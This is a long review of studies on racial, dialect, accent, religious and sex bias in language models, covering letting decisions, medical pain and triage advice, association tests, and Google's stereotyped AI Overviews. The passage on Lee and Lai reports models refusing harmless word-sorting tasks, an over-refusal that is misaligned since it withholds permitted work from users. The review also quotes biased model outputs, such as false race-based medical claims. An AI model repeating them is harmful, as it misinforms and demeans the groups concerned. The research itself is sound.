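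The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the standard version scored 0.5 points higher on average and the standard deviation was 1, d would be 0.5. A rise in d can mean that the gap has grown or become more consistent across pairs. Either change would matter to a letting agency, since even a small penalty can move someone down a ranking if the chatbot applies it every time. Other versions of Llama showed broadly similar trends, but not a consistent increase in covert bias.

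In the audits that used names, by contrast, models usually ranked identical applications equally. Tweets in two dialects are visibly different, so a tie may be a less obvious answer. The models were also rating the tweets, not their writers, so a low score for "sophistication" might reflect an informal style. That explanation works less well for "intelligence" or "aggression".

### Naming the dialect

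Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which tweets were in African American English widened the gap. They say this contradicts earlier findings that models are more positive when a group is named. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) similarly found that telling a model that somebody spoke a dialect increased its bias more than showing it text in that dialect. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made biased decisions about them.

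The studies conflict less than they seem, because they used different labels. Hofmann and colleagues described people as "Black" or "white", while the newer studies named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to discourage insults about racial groups, but they may have paid much less attention to labels such as "African American Vernacular English" or "Bavarian". If so, those labels would still carry the associations that the models learned in pretraining.

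An audit that compares dialect with a stated identity needs more than one measure. The models that Haq and Saldías tested refused less often when users wrote in dialect than when users said they were Black, but dialect made the answers more negative, especially about politics and religion. Counting only refusals would have suggested that the models treated dialect speakers better.

### Race or prestige

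A model that rates African American English poorly may be responding to race, to the dialect's low social standing, or to both. Comparing the dialect only with Standard American English can't separate these explanations, because the two varieties differ in both racial association and social standing.

Abdullah and Rita Orji, of Dalhousie University in Canada, designed an experiment to test whether models react to race or to prestige. Their paper won a best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2026. They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. Both are used mainly by Black speakers, but the standard variety has much higher status in formal settings. If models react to race, they should rate both Nigerian varieties lower, as well as African American English. If they react to prestige, they should rate Pidgin and African American English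 lower but treat Nigerian Standard English much like its American counterpart.

Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how the researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They gave these to ten open models and measured the probability of words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable". The models judged each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, so the researchers could see whether bias changed as the relationship became closer. This produced more than half a million scores, but they all come from the same 260 groups of sentences, so they provide less evidence than that many independent scores would.

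The models associated the varieties with different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News, which is compatible with both explanations. The most informative comparison is between Nigerian Standard English and Standard American English, because both have high status but their speakers usually differ in race.

Even that comparison works only if a model recognises Nigerian Standard English as Nigerian. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT had to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. ChatGPT exaggerated the variety's features and drew heavily on Pidgin. If a model confuses the two varieties when it writes, it may also confuse them when it judges speakers, and could apply its bias against one variety to speakers of the other.

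The German research suggests that race isn't necessary for this kind of bias. Speakers of Bavarian and Standard German mostly belong to the same racial group, but Germans have long associated dialects such as Bavarian with peasants and rural life, and models had evidently learned those associations. A model can learn a prejudice about class from one set of texts and about race from another, so the German research doesn't show that prestige explains all the bias against African American English.

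### Accents in spoken answers

Some newer models can process recordings directly, so accent may affect their judgements even when dialect doesn't. Researchers at the University of Washington tested four models on spoken answers like those in job interviews and language tests, using the same script in five accents. In November, Schlosser (2026) reported in *Accent bias* that models from Google and OpenAI gave higher scores to American and British speakers than to Chinese and Nigerian speakers.

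The researchers used synthetic voices, which make it easier to change only the accent, and checked the results with 52 speakers. The models transcribed the answers accurately but still gave some accents lower scores, so the lower scores were not caused by misheard words.

The study can't separate race from prestige or familiarity, because American and British accents probably have an advantage in all three. It does show that two people can receive unequal treatment even when they use exactly the same words. An employer could reduce the problem by transcribing each interview and giving the model only the text. The transcript would still contain dialect, though, and this approach wouldn't work for a language test of pronunciation. Examiners for such a test would need to decide which features of pronunciation make speech harder to understand and which only reveal where somebody comes from.

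### Do models only penalise informal writing?

One objection to the experiments with tweets is that the models may be biased against informal or careless writing, whoever wrote it. The translations into Standard American English changed more than the grammar. In the tweet about bad dreams, "cus" became "because", although people of every race write "cus" in messages to friends. A teacher or recruiter might prefer the translated version for reasons unrelated to race.

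Hofmann and colleagues tested parts of this objection directly. They measured stereotype strength, the average score for the stereotypical adjectives from 1933 minus the average score for the other adjectives. African American English had a stereotype strength of 0.097. They then randomly changed about a quarter of the words in the standard versions, by adding, deleting or replacing letters or whole words. This noisy text had a strength of 0.048.

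Random mistakes alone produced about half the effect of the dialect, even though the text containing them was much harder for the models to predict. Some of these mistakes had accidentally recreated features of African American English, such as leaving out "is". When the researchers tested "he am going", a mistake that doesn't occur in the dialect, it produced no stereotype. This suggests that the models weren't reacting to every departure from standard grammar.

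They also compared African American English with two other varieties, using short stories instead of tweets. African American English had a stereotype strength of 0.029, compared with 0.015 for Appalachian English, which is common in a mostly white and relatively poor region of the United States. Indian English had a strength of 0.006, which wasn't distinguishable from zero. In a comparison of single words, "finna", which means "about to" in African American English, evoked the stereotypes about twice as strongly as "fixin to", the Southern phrase it comes from.

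These averages hide differences between the models. In RoBERTa, Indian English evoked the stereotypes almost as strongly as African American English (0.046 versus 0.053). In T5, none of the three varieties had a statistically significant effect in the stories. The researchers ran all these checks only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so they provide little evidence about models that have gone through post-training.

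The German research provides better evidence about newer models. According to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), the bias against dialect speakers remained when the researchers compared the dialects with Standard German containing artificial errors. This counters the claim that models react only to odd spelling or grammar, though it can't show that they react to race. Larger models in the same family were more biased, as Hofmann and colleagues had found in English.

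Informal writing also differs from writing with artificial errors, since someone who writes "gonna check it out lol" has made no random mistakes. A fairer control would be casual messages by white Americans with the same meaning and amount of slang. Hofmann and colleagues came closest in a second version of their experiment, which compared tweets in African American English with unrelated tweets that people had written in Standard American English. The stereotypes appeared there too, though the two sets of tweets may also have differed in subject.

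Separate evidence shows that models respond strongly to style. *It's How You Ask* (Field, 2026) studied features that are more common in women's writing, such as hedges ("perhaps") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). All four models tested wrote shorter, less formal and less sophisticated documents when requests had these features, even after the analysis adjusted for the complexity of the request. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no effect. A model can therefore give women worse service on average without responding to the user's sex itself.

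The same may be true of race, since dialect changed OLMo 2's answers in Tonneau and colleagues' tests even though the model never inferred that the writers were Black. The objection is therefore partly right about the cause, because some of the effect comes from non-standard writing in general. The evidence so far doesn't show how much of the rest depends on race. The distinction matters less to the applicants, who lose the flat either way, but it could matter in an American court, where a penalty for dialect might be easier to challenge as disparate impact than as intentional discrimination.

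### Worse answers and misread messages

Dialect can also affect how well a model helps people. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested ChatGPT with messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The replies were worse for some varieties, partly because the models didn't fully understand them.

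*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* cites a study in which almost all of the widely used models tested did worse on reasoning questions in African American English than on equivalent questions in standard English. Some of their answers were irrelevant, evasive or incoherent. These are quality-of-service harms, which can occur even when a model doesn't stereotype the speaker.

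Models may also misjudge the mood of a message. *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models* (Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, 2025), a preliminary study, found that models were more likely to classify African American English as negative in sentiment. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often. A letting agency that used such a model to sort tenants' messages might treat an ordinary repair request as an angry complaint.

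### Reducing dialect bias

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training a model to give tweets in African American English the same scores it had given to the Standard American English versions. When Llama 3.1 8B rated tweets separately, this reduced the bias in its ratings of intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation. The improvement didn't hold consistently when the model compared tweets side by side, which is closer to what a ranking requires. Instructions not to discriminate reduced the bias in most cases, but the effect depended on the wording and varied between runs.

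Kalluri, one of the researchers on the *Nature* study, goes further and wants policymakers to consider banning language models from hiring, academic assessment and legal decisions, according to Stanford HAI. The results of the hypothetical trials are a good reason to keep models from judging defendants. The case for a ban in hiring is less clear, because human recruiters also discriminate and the experiments didn't compare them with models on the same applications.

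Orji recommends that organisations test a model on the dialects its users speak before introducing it. The test should cover the finished product. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that researchers don't yet know whether or how dialect bias in a model carries over to chatbots built on it. They also found that the usual tests of models don't transfer easily to chatbots.

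A letting agency could avoid some of the risk by limiting what the model reads. If a form collected each applicant's income, references and moving date, the agency could rank people on those answers and leave their messages for a member of staff. That person might have the same prejudices as the landlords in the telephone tests, so the agency would still need to compare who gets a viewing.

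## Medical advice and treatment

Black patients in the United States get less treatment for pain than white patients. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-room study in which 57% of Black patients with a broken limb received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients who reported similar pain. In a study of nearly a million children with appendicitis, Black children in severe pain were less likely to receive opioids, the appropriate treatment. A language model learns from text by and about the medical profession, so it could learn the same pattern.

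### False beliefs and unequal advice

Hoffman and colleagues (a different group from Hofmann and colleagues, who studied dialect) looked for a cause in what doctors believe about Black people's bodies. They gave 222 white medical students and trainee doctors two invented cases, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. They also judged 15 statements about biological differences between the races, 11 of them false. About half of the participants thought at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. 40% of first-year students and 25% of trainee doctors accepted the false claim that Black people have thicker skin than white people.

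Trainees who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were less accurate. Those who accepted few of them rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no bias in treatment. This correlation doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the lower ratings.

A model might state a debunked racial claim as fact, such as the one about skin. Or it might say nothing false about race but give different advice when only the patient's race changes. An expert can spot a false claim in a single answer, but has to compare answers about different patients to find unequal advice.

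In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) repeated Hoffman and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They gave the models the same cases and statements, along with each trainee's age, sex and year of training. GPT-4 accepted 9% of the false statements about race, the human trainees 12% and Gemini Pro 24%, but pain ratings didn't differ significantly by race.

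Deb and Rodman analysed people and models together and found that raters with more false beliefs were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating. They conclude that the models' beliefs and practices resemble those of humans. That conclusion seems too strong, because the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the link holds for GPT-4 alone.

### Chatbots in 2023

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of false claims. Four doctors wrote nine questions, and the researchers ran each one five times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Two doctors checked all 45 answers from each model, and a third settled disagreements.

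Every model repeated debunked claims in some answers. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and older formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, which can make failing kidneys look healthier than they are. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race in the calculation even when the question didn't mention it, and justified this with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. When asked about lung capacity, the models mentioned race only if the question did. In one such answer, GPT-4 stated that normal values were 10–15% lower for Black people.

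All four models gave false information about skin thickness but correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that post-training may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods. That is plausible, since a rater without medical training would probably recognise a racist claim about brains but not an outdated formula for kidney function.

The researchers counted any false claim as notable, which makes sense when looking for dangers but doesn't show how often doctors would see a false claim. Five runs can also miss a problem. If a model makes a false claim in 10% of its answers to a question, the claim will be absent from all five answers 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

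Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, focused more on unequal treatment. They had GPT-4 write teaching cases, diagnose patients, plan their care and judge them as people. The teaching cases stereotyped patients and misrepresented who gets each disease. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reports that the researchers used 19 cases in their tests. For women who were short of breath, GPT-4 prioritized panic disorder over pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. For patients from ethnic minorities, it prioritized sexually transmitted infections such as HIV and syphilis.

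Zack and colleagues acknowledge that some of these associations may reflect how common the diseases are in each group. So, unlike a hiring recommendation, a diagnosis that changes with race isn't always a mistake. But a woman with a clot in her lung could die if a doctor follows the model and treats her for panic.

In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict what would happen to real patients. The models tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. A hospital that planned its care around such predictions could end up reserving more of it for white patients.

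### Audits of emergency care

Newer audits are much larger. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an experiment that Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. The models occasionally changed their recommendations even though the medical details were identical. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and they more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

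According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models were also more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. The models recommended more care for Black patients, whereas the human pattern is undertreatment. This can still harm Black patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and no benefit.

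A paired audit can show that advice changed, but not which version was right. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) addressed this by checking changes in emergency priority against patients' outcomes. Young and Matthews (2026), summarising the results in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, report that models made harmful changes to patients' priority when the notes mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, age or frequent visits, but not when they mentioned race, language or insurance. The models could still harm Black patients disproportionately, because Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be homeless.

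The evidence on race itself is mixed. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps by race and sex when models sorted emergency patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of either in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise the public directly. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients.

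The margin of error for this 2.7-point difference runs from about −8 to +14 points, so the result is compatible with no bias, a moderate bias against white patients, or a serious bias against Black patients. In one case, a diabetic emergency with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in four of eight answers about Black patients and one of eight about white patients. If chance alone had distributed these five errors, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time.

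Ramaswamy and colleagues found clearer evidence of a danger to everyone. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. Those answers covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic emergencies. In a separate test, ChatGPT Health didn't underestimate any of four classic emergencies, including stroke.

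### Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews tested whether newer models reproduce the disparity in pain care. Their first study used six cases, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each patient was a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The request either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, with two names for each group. Four fairly small open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

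The researchers compared the answers about each patient with those about a white man with the same condition. They gave both requests the same "seed", a number that sets a model's random choices, to reduce random variation between the answers.

The cases in Young and Matthews's pilot included the patient's own pain score. The models copied this score in 61% to 100% of their answers, which would have hidden any bias in the ratings. Young and Matthews therefore replaced it with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room and grimacing.

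In the 2,880 answers, the largest differences from the white man were 0.12 points for pain and 10 percentage points for strong opioids. No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of men with white names, but nearly all of this gap came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups scored an average of 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker and only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh, the other white man. An audit that used only Greg Baker to represent white men could have reported a bias against them.

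Six cases were too few to settle the question of opioids, since the results couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. For the second study, Young and Matthews added 50 cases a clinician had written for Q-Pain, an older test of bias in pain treatment. They tested 17 models, some with more than one setting (such as step-by-step reasoning on or off), for a total of 24 configurations. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models with up to 501 billion weights.

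This produced 58,080 answers and 1,386 comparisons with white men. None of the differences was significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives. Equivalence tests gave stronger evidence about pain ratings, ruling out any difference of one point or more. Doctors usually treat a change of about two points as important to patients. On the clinician's cases, the tests ruled out a difference of a quarter point or more in 237 of 238 comparisons.

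The evidence on opioids is weaker. In 9 of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, the researchers couldn't rule out a 10-point difference in how often a model offered an opioid. The same was true of 16 comparisons for the high dose. More than half of the configurations tested on these cases offered opioids to white men at least 95% of the time. For those models, offering an opioid was a poor test of how they make difficult choices.

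Six differences did pass a less strict correction, applied separately within each configuration, and all favoured Black patients. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The differences in pain ratings were at most 0.17 points. All six appeared when the request stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that post-training may teach models to take care when someone mentions race, though they didn't test this.

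More opioids don't necessarily mean better treatment. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* cites a 2024 American study in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than white patients to receive opioids alone. Combining painkillers usually controls pain better than opioids alone and carries less risk of dependency.

The results differed far more between models than between patients. The table gives results for seven configurations on the clinician's cases, with race and sex stated. The last column shows the largest difference from the white man's pain rating, and a plus sign means the other patient's rating was higher.

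| Model | White man's pain rating | White men offered a high dose | Largest difference for another patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, run locally | 7.51 | 6% | +0.05 (Hispanic woman) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 7.59 | 11% | +0.15 (Black man) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.59 | 26% | +0.05 (Hispanic woman) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.61 | 33% | −0.07 (Asian woman) |
| Beam, reasoning on | 7.97 | 48% | +0.17 (Black woman) |
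| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.30 | 50% | −0.09 (white woman) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.73 | 93% | −0.02 (Black woman) |

The same model could give very different advice depending on where it ran. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose to white men 6% of the time on the researchers' own computer and 31% of the time through a commercial service. The service stored the model's weights at higher precision and used different software, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

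Q-Pain's reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer a low dose of opioids. The share of answers that matched it ranged from 5% to 85%, though a higher dose might be reasonable for some patients. The test also can't show whether a model would withhold opioids from someone who shouldn't have them.

Young and Matthews describe their work as exploratory. They didn't register their plans in advance, and they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. They also required short, structured answers to single requests, so they may have missed biases that would appear in a longer conversation.

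### Why reviews call bias "pervasive"

Young and Matthews cite two reviews, of 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias as pervasive in medical uses of these models. This is partly because reviews include older models. Q-Pain found significant differences by race and sex in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain. Young and Matthews tested newer models on the same cases and found no such disadvantage, although they also changed the answer format.

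The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 gave both kinds of result. In tests by Zack and colleagues, it produced stereotyped diagnoses. But when a separate team led by Cameron Young gave 40 real pain cases to GPT-4 and Gemini, changing the patient's race and sex had no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

The tasks were very different. Writing a teaching case requires inventing the patient, which leaves much more room for stereotypes than rating the pain of someone with a broken thigh bone. In Young and Matthews's second study, the medical details accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in each configuration's ratings of the clinician's cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, also found that bias varied with the task and the model. Output from one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed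 less pain medication.

The way an audit signals race also matters. Most medical audits state the patient's race outright, which may make a model more careful. Names can be used instead, but models often fail to connect them with a race. Young and Matthews used both methods but did not test dialect, which has led to much harsher judgements in other settings. They also cite a study in which a single sentence of stigmatising language in a patient's notes led models to recommend less aggressive treatment.

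Some reported bias may be noise. In an earlier audit of emergency decisions, Young and Matthews found that changing only the patient's sex altered 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. That range overlaps the noise floors Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for medical decisions, so noise alone could explain the lower figures, but probably not the highest. In the new audit, changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the request.

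Differences in statistical power between studies can also make similar models look different. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded too few errors to detect even a fairly large racial gap, while an audit with 1.7 million answers can detect a gap too small to affect anyone's care. The sixfold difference in mental health recommendations found by Omar and colleagues is large enough to affect care, and is a good reason to take bias in emergency care seriously, whatever the results for pain.

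### What a hospital can infer

A hospital that uses one of the audited models for brief pain assessments can reasonably expect it not to rate a patient's pain a full point lower because the request states that the patient is Black. The audit doesn't support the same expectation for diagnosis, psychiatric referrals or long medical records. It also doesn't establish that the hospital's own version of a model will recommend the same doses, because Gemma 3's answers changed considerably between two ways of running it.

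Emily Alsentzer, one of Zack's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that doctors find it very hard to detect systematic bias when they look at individual cases. The hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors to notice bias and would have to test the finished system on realistic notes, including some that mention homelessness or psychiatric illness. It would then need to compare the system's recommendations for similar patients in different groups.

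Even a model that responds the same way to identical notes can pass on a disparity already in them. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. If a doctor writes "5 out of 10" for a patient whose pain is an 8, a model that copies scores, as those in the pilot did, will repeat the mistake. Asking patients to enter their own scores would help prevent this.

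## Stereotypes in answers and worse service by language

Employers and hospitals use models to make decisions about individuals, but most people encounter AI when they ask a chatbot or search engine a question. The answer can insult a whole group even if nobody acts on it, and it can be worse when the question is in Yoruba than when it is in English.

### Muslims and violence in GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received because it had not yet been post-trained on people's ratings. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave it the words "Two Muslims walked into a", a typical opening for a joke. The continuation was violent in 66 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% when "Christians" replaced "Muslims". When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy about the word "Muslim", 23% of the answers were "terrorist"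 or a related word.

The 66% is probably too high, because Abid and colleagues counted a continuation as violent if it contained any keyword on a list. The list included "shot", so a joke about two men ordering shots of vodka would count. But this mistake can happen with any religion, so it's unlikely to explain most of the gap between Muslims and Christians.

OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 using people's ratings. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the experiment on the new version, but counted only continuations in which the named character committed a violent crime. Just 5 of 600 qualified, though all five were about Muslims. When they replaced the religions with invented names typical of each one, 30 of 480 continuations were violent: 18 for Muslim names, 8 for Christian names and 4 for Hindu names.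 Bombs and terrorism appeared only in the stories about Muslims.

The retraining had worked much better on the word "Muslim" than on names that suggest a person is Muslim. Similarly, later post-training improved what models said about "Black people" but not about writers of African American English. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that still found an association between Muslims and violence.

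### How an association test works

Psychologists have long suspected that people hold prejudices they won't admit to in a survey. The Implicit Association Test tries to detect them by measuring how quickly people respond. In the race version, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. At first, one key is for white faces and pleasant words, and the other is for Black faces and unpleasant words. Then the pairings switch. Most people are slower after the switch, which suggests that the first pairing is more familiar to them.

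Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test for chatbots, using word choices instead of speed. They gave a model a shuffled list of words, some about home and some about work, and told it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

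If Julia gets five home words and two work words, and Ben gets two home words and five work words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no preference, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2. GPT-4 did very well on ordinary bias tests. When a question didn't give enough information to tell which of two people was at fault, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But on the association test, the models on average showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, sex, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gave it a score of 1.

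That example is weaker evidence of racial bias than it looks, because "black" and "white" are also colours, and English has associated black with gloom and mourning for centuries. When the researchers used names of African origin instead, the bias was smaller, and they found none for Asian and Hispanic names. Names are better evidence about race, but models often fail to connect them with a racial group, which could make the bias look smaller than it is.

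Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model that scores zero on the test, because it might lack the knowledge needed to detect a stereotype in someone else's writing. They recommend using the test to find areas that need a closer look.

### Reasoning before answering

The models Bai and colleagues tested answered immediately, but many newer ones first reason step by step, which may change the result. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same test to four families of models with and without reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that produced the most consistent bias in the original study, so the averages below are probably higher than a wider selection would give.

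| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced Claude's score but made little or no difference to Gemini's or Llama's. The OpenAI comparison is harder to interpret because it uses two models that may differ in more than reasoning. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, also found no significant benefit from reasoning when they compared two DeepSeek models on medical stereotypes.

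Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "restore" and "cause", which have nothing to do with social groups but usually appear near positive or negative words. Reasoning didn't reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Perhaps it lets some models recognize that a question concerns race or sex and apply what they learned in post-training.

### Counting reasoning tokens

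Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for a measure closer to human reaction times. They counted the tokens that five models generated in their reasoning before answering. In one test, they told a model always to sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then asked where "Steve" belonged. The correct answer follows directly from either rule, so the reversed one shouldn't be harder.

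Four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B) generally used more tokens when the rule went against a stereotype. The difference was largest for o3-mini, which used 53% more on average. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used more tokens when the rule followed a stereotype about race or sex, but behaved like the others in tests about flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people.

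The models also tended to refuse opposite kinds of requests. Claude refused 21% of all requests, and 84% of those refusals involved rules that followed a stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 6%, and 85% of its refusals involved rules that went against one. Lee and Lai find o3-mini's pattern worrying because a model that refuses to pair Black Americans with pleasant words could reinforce the stereotype. They left refusals out of their main analysis because refusing takes more tokens.

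Extra tokens may not be evidence of bias. They show that a pairing is unusual for the model, which could be true of any unfamiliar instruction. The models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, and nobody would call that a prejudice that needs correcting. If a model gives the right answer after 192 tokens instead of 64, the user loses only a moment. In a real decision, longer reasoning about an unexpected case might even help.

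Claude's results make the measure even harder to interpret. Its reasoning discussed the task's relevance to bias in 88% of cases and often named the Implicit Association Test. These mentions don't seem to explain its extra tokens, because it named the test more often when the rule went against a stereotype, which is when it used fewer tokens. Lee and Lai say they can't explain the pattern. They call it "implicit bias-like", which seems about right. The token counts are good evidence that stereotypes from the training text still affect how these models process requests, but weak evidence that anybody gets worse treatment.

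### Do associations predict decisions?

Bai and colleagues tried to answer this by asking GPT-4 to make a decision after each association test. For example, it might write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then say which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. When its association score was one point higher, the odds of a stereotypical decision were about 2.7 times as high. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

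There are two reasons to be careful with this result. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, and a language model bases each new word on everything before it, including its own answers, so after writing "Ben" beside "management", it might give Ben the management workshop for consistency. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-4 had to give each role to someone. There was less bias when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time.

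Jia and colleagues found a similar link in medicine, using ten models, but the decisions they tested were also rather artificial. In one, the model had to say which of two surgeons operating together should be "confident" and which "submissive", a choice hospitals never have to make. Young and Matthews tested a decision hospitals do make, how to treat pain, and found no statistically significant disadvantage for Black patients.

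Psychologists also disagree about whether bias scores predict people's decisions. Lee and Lai cite research linking implicit bias to discrimination in jobs, healthcare and criminal justice. But *Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)* (2023) cites a review in which eight of nine studies found no significant correlation between doctors' scores on the race IAT and their clinical decisions. For both people and models, a high bias score is a reason to test actual decisions, and the results of that test should count for more than the score.

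### Google's advice about being alone with someone

In August 2026, people making ordinary searches found stereotypes in AI Overviews, the widely used summaries that Google places above its search results. After a Reddit user noticed a problem, Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched for "I'm alone with an African" and described the results in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone*. The summary advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door and call the emergency services. A search about an Indian produced a similar warning, while a search about a Briton suggested making a cup of tea.

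On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video comparing the summaries from two searches, one about an Italian and one about an Algerian. The summary about the Italian recommended enjoying the "charm", though it also advised listening to one's intuition, while the one about the Algerian soon gave the number for the police.

Google had already replied on 20 August that the results "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said that the answers varied with the exact search and that the problem wasn't specific to any one group. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google also pointed to the word "alone" in the searches. That word may explain why the summaries mentioned danger, since a frightened person might search that way, but it can't explain why the answers differed, because every search contained it.

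By 26 August the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context, according to *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026). But two days later, *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026), an article for an Italian fact-checking site, reported that some summaries were still discriminatory.

Chatbots showed the same problem as Google's search engine. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026), published by the French news site Next, reports tests of similar phrases on these three chatbots. All three were more favourable to the Western nationalities tested than to several African ones, and presented Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded to the bare statement, but ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when the statement was rephrased as a direct question. Hajdari's account of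 these tests includes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic.

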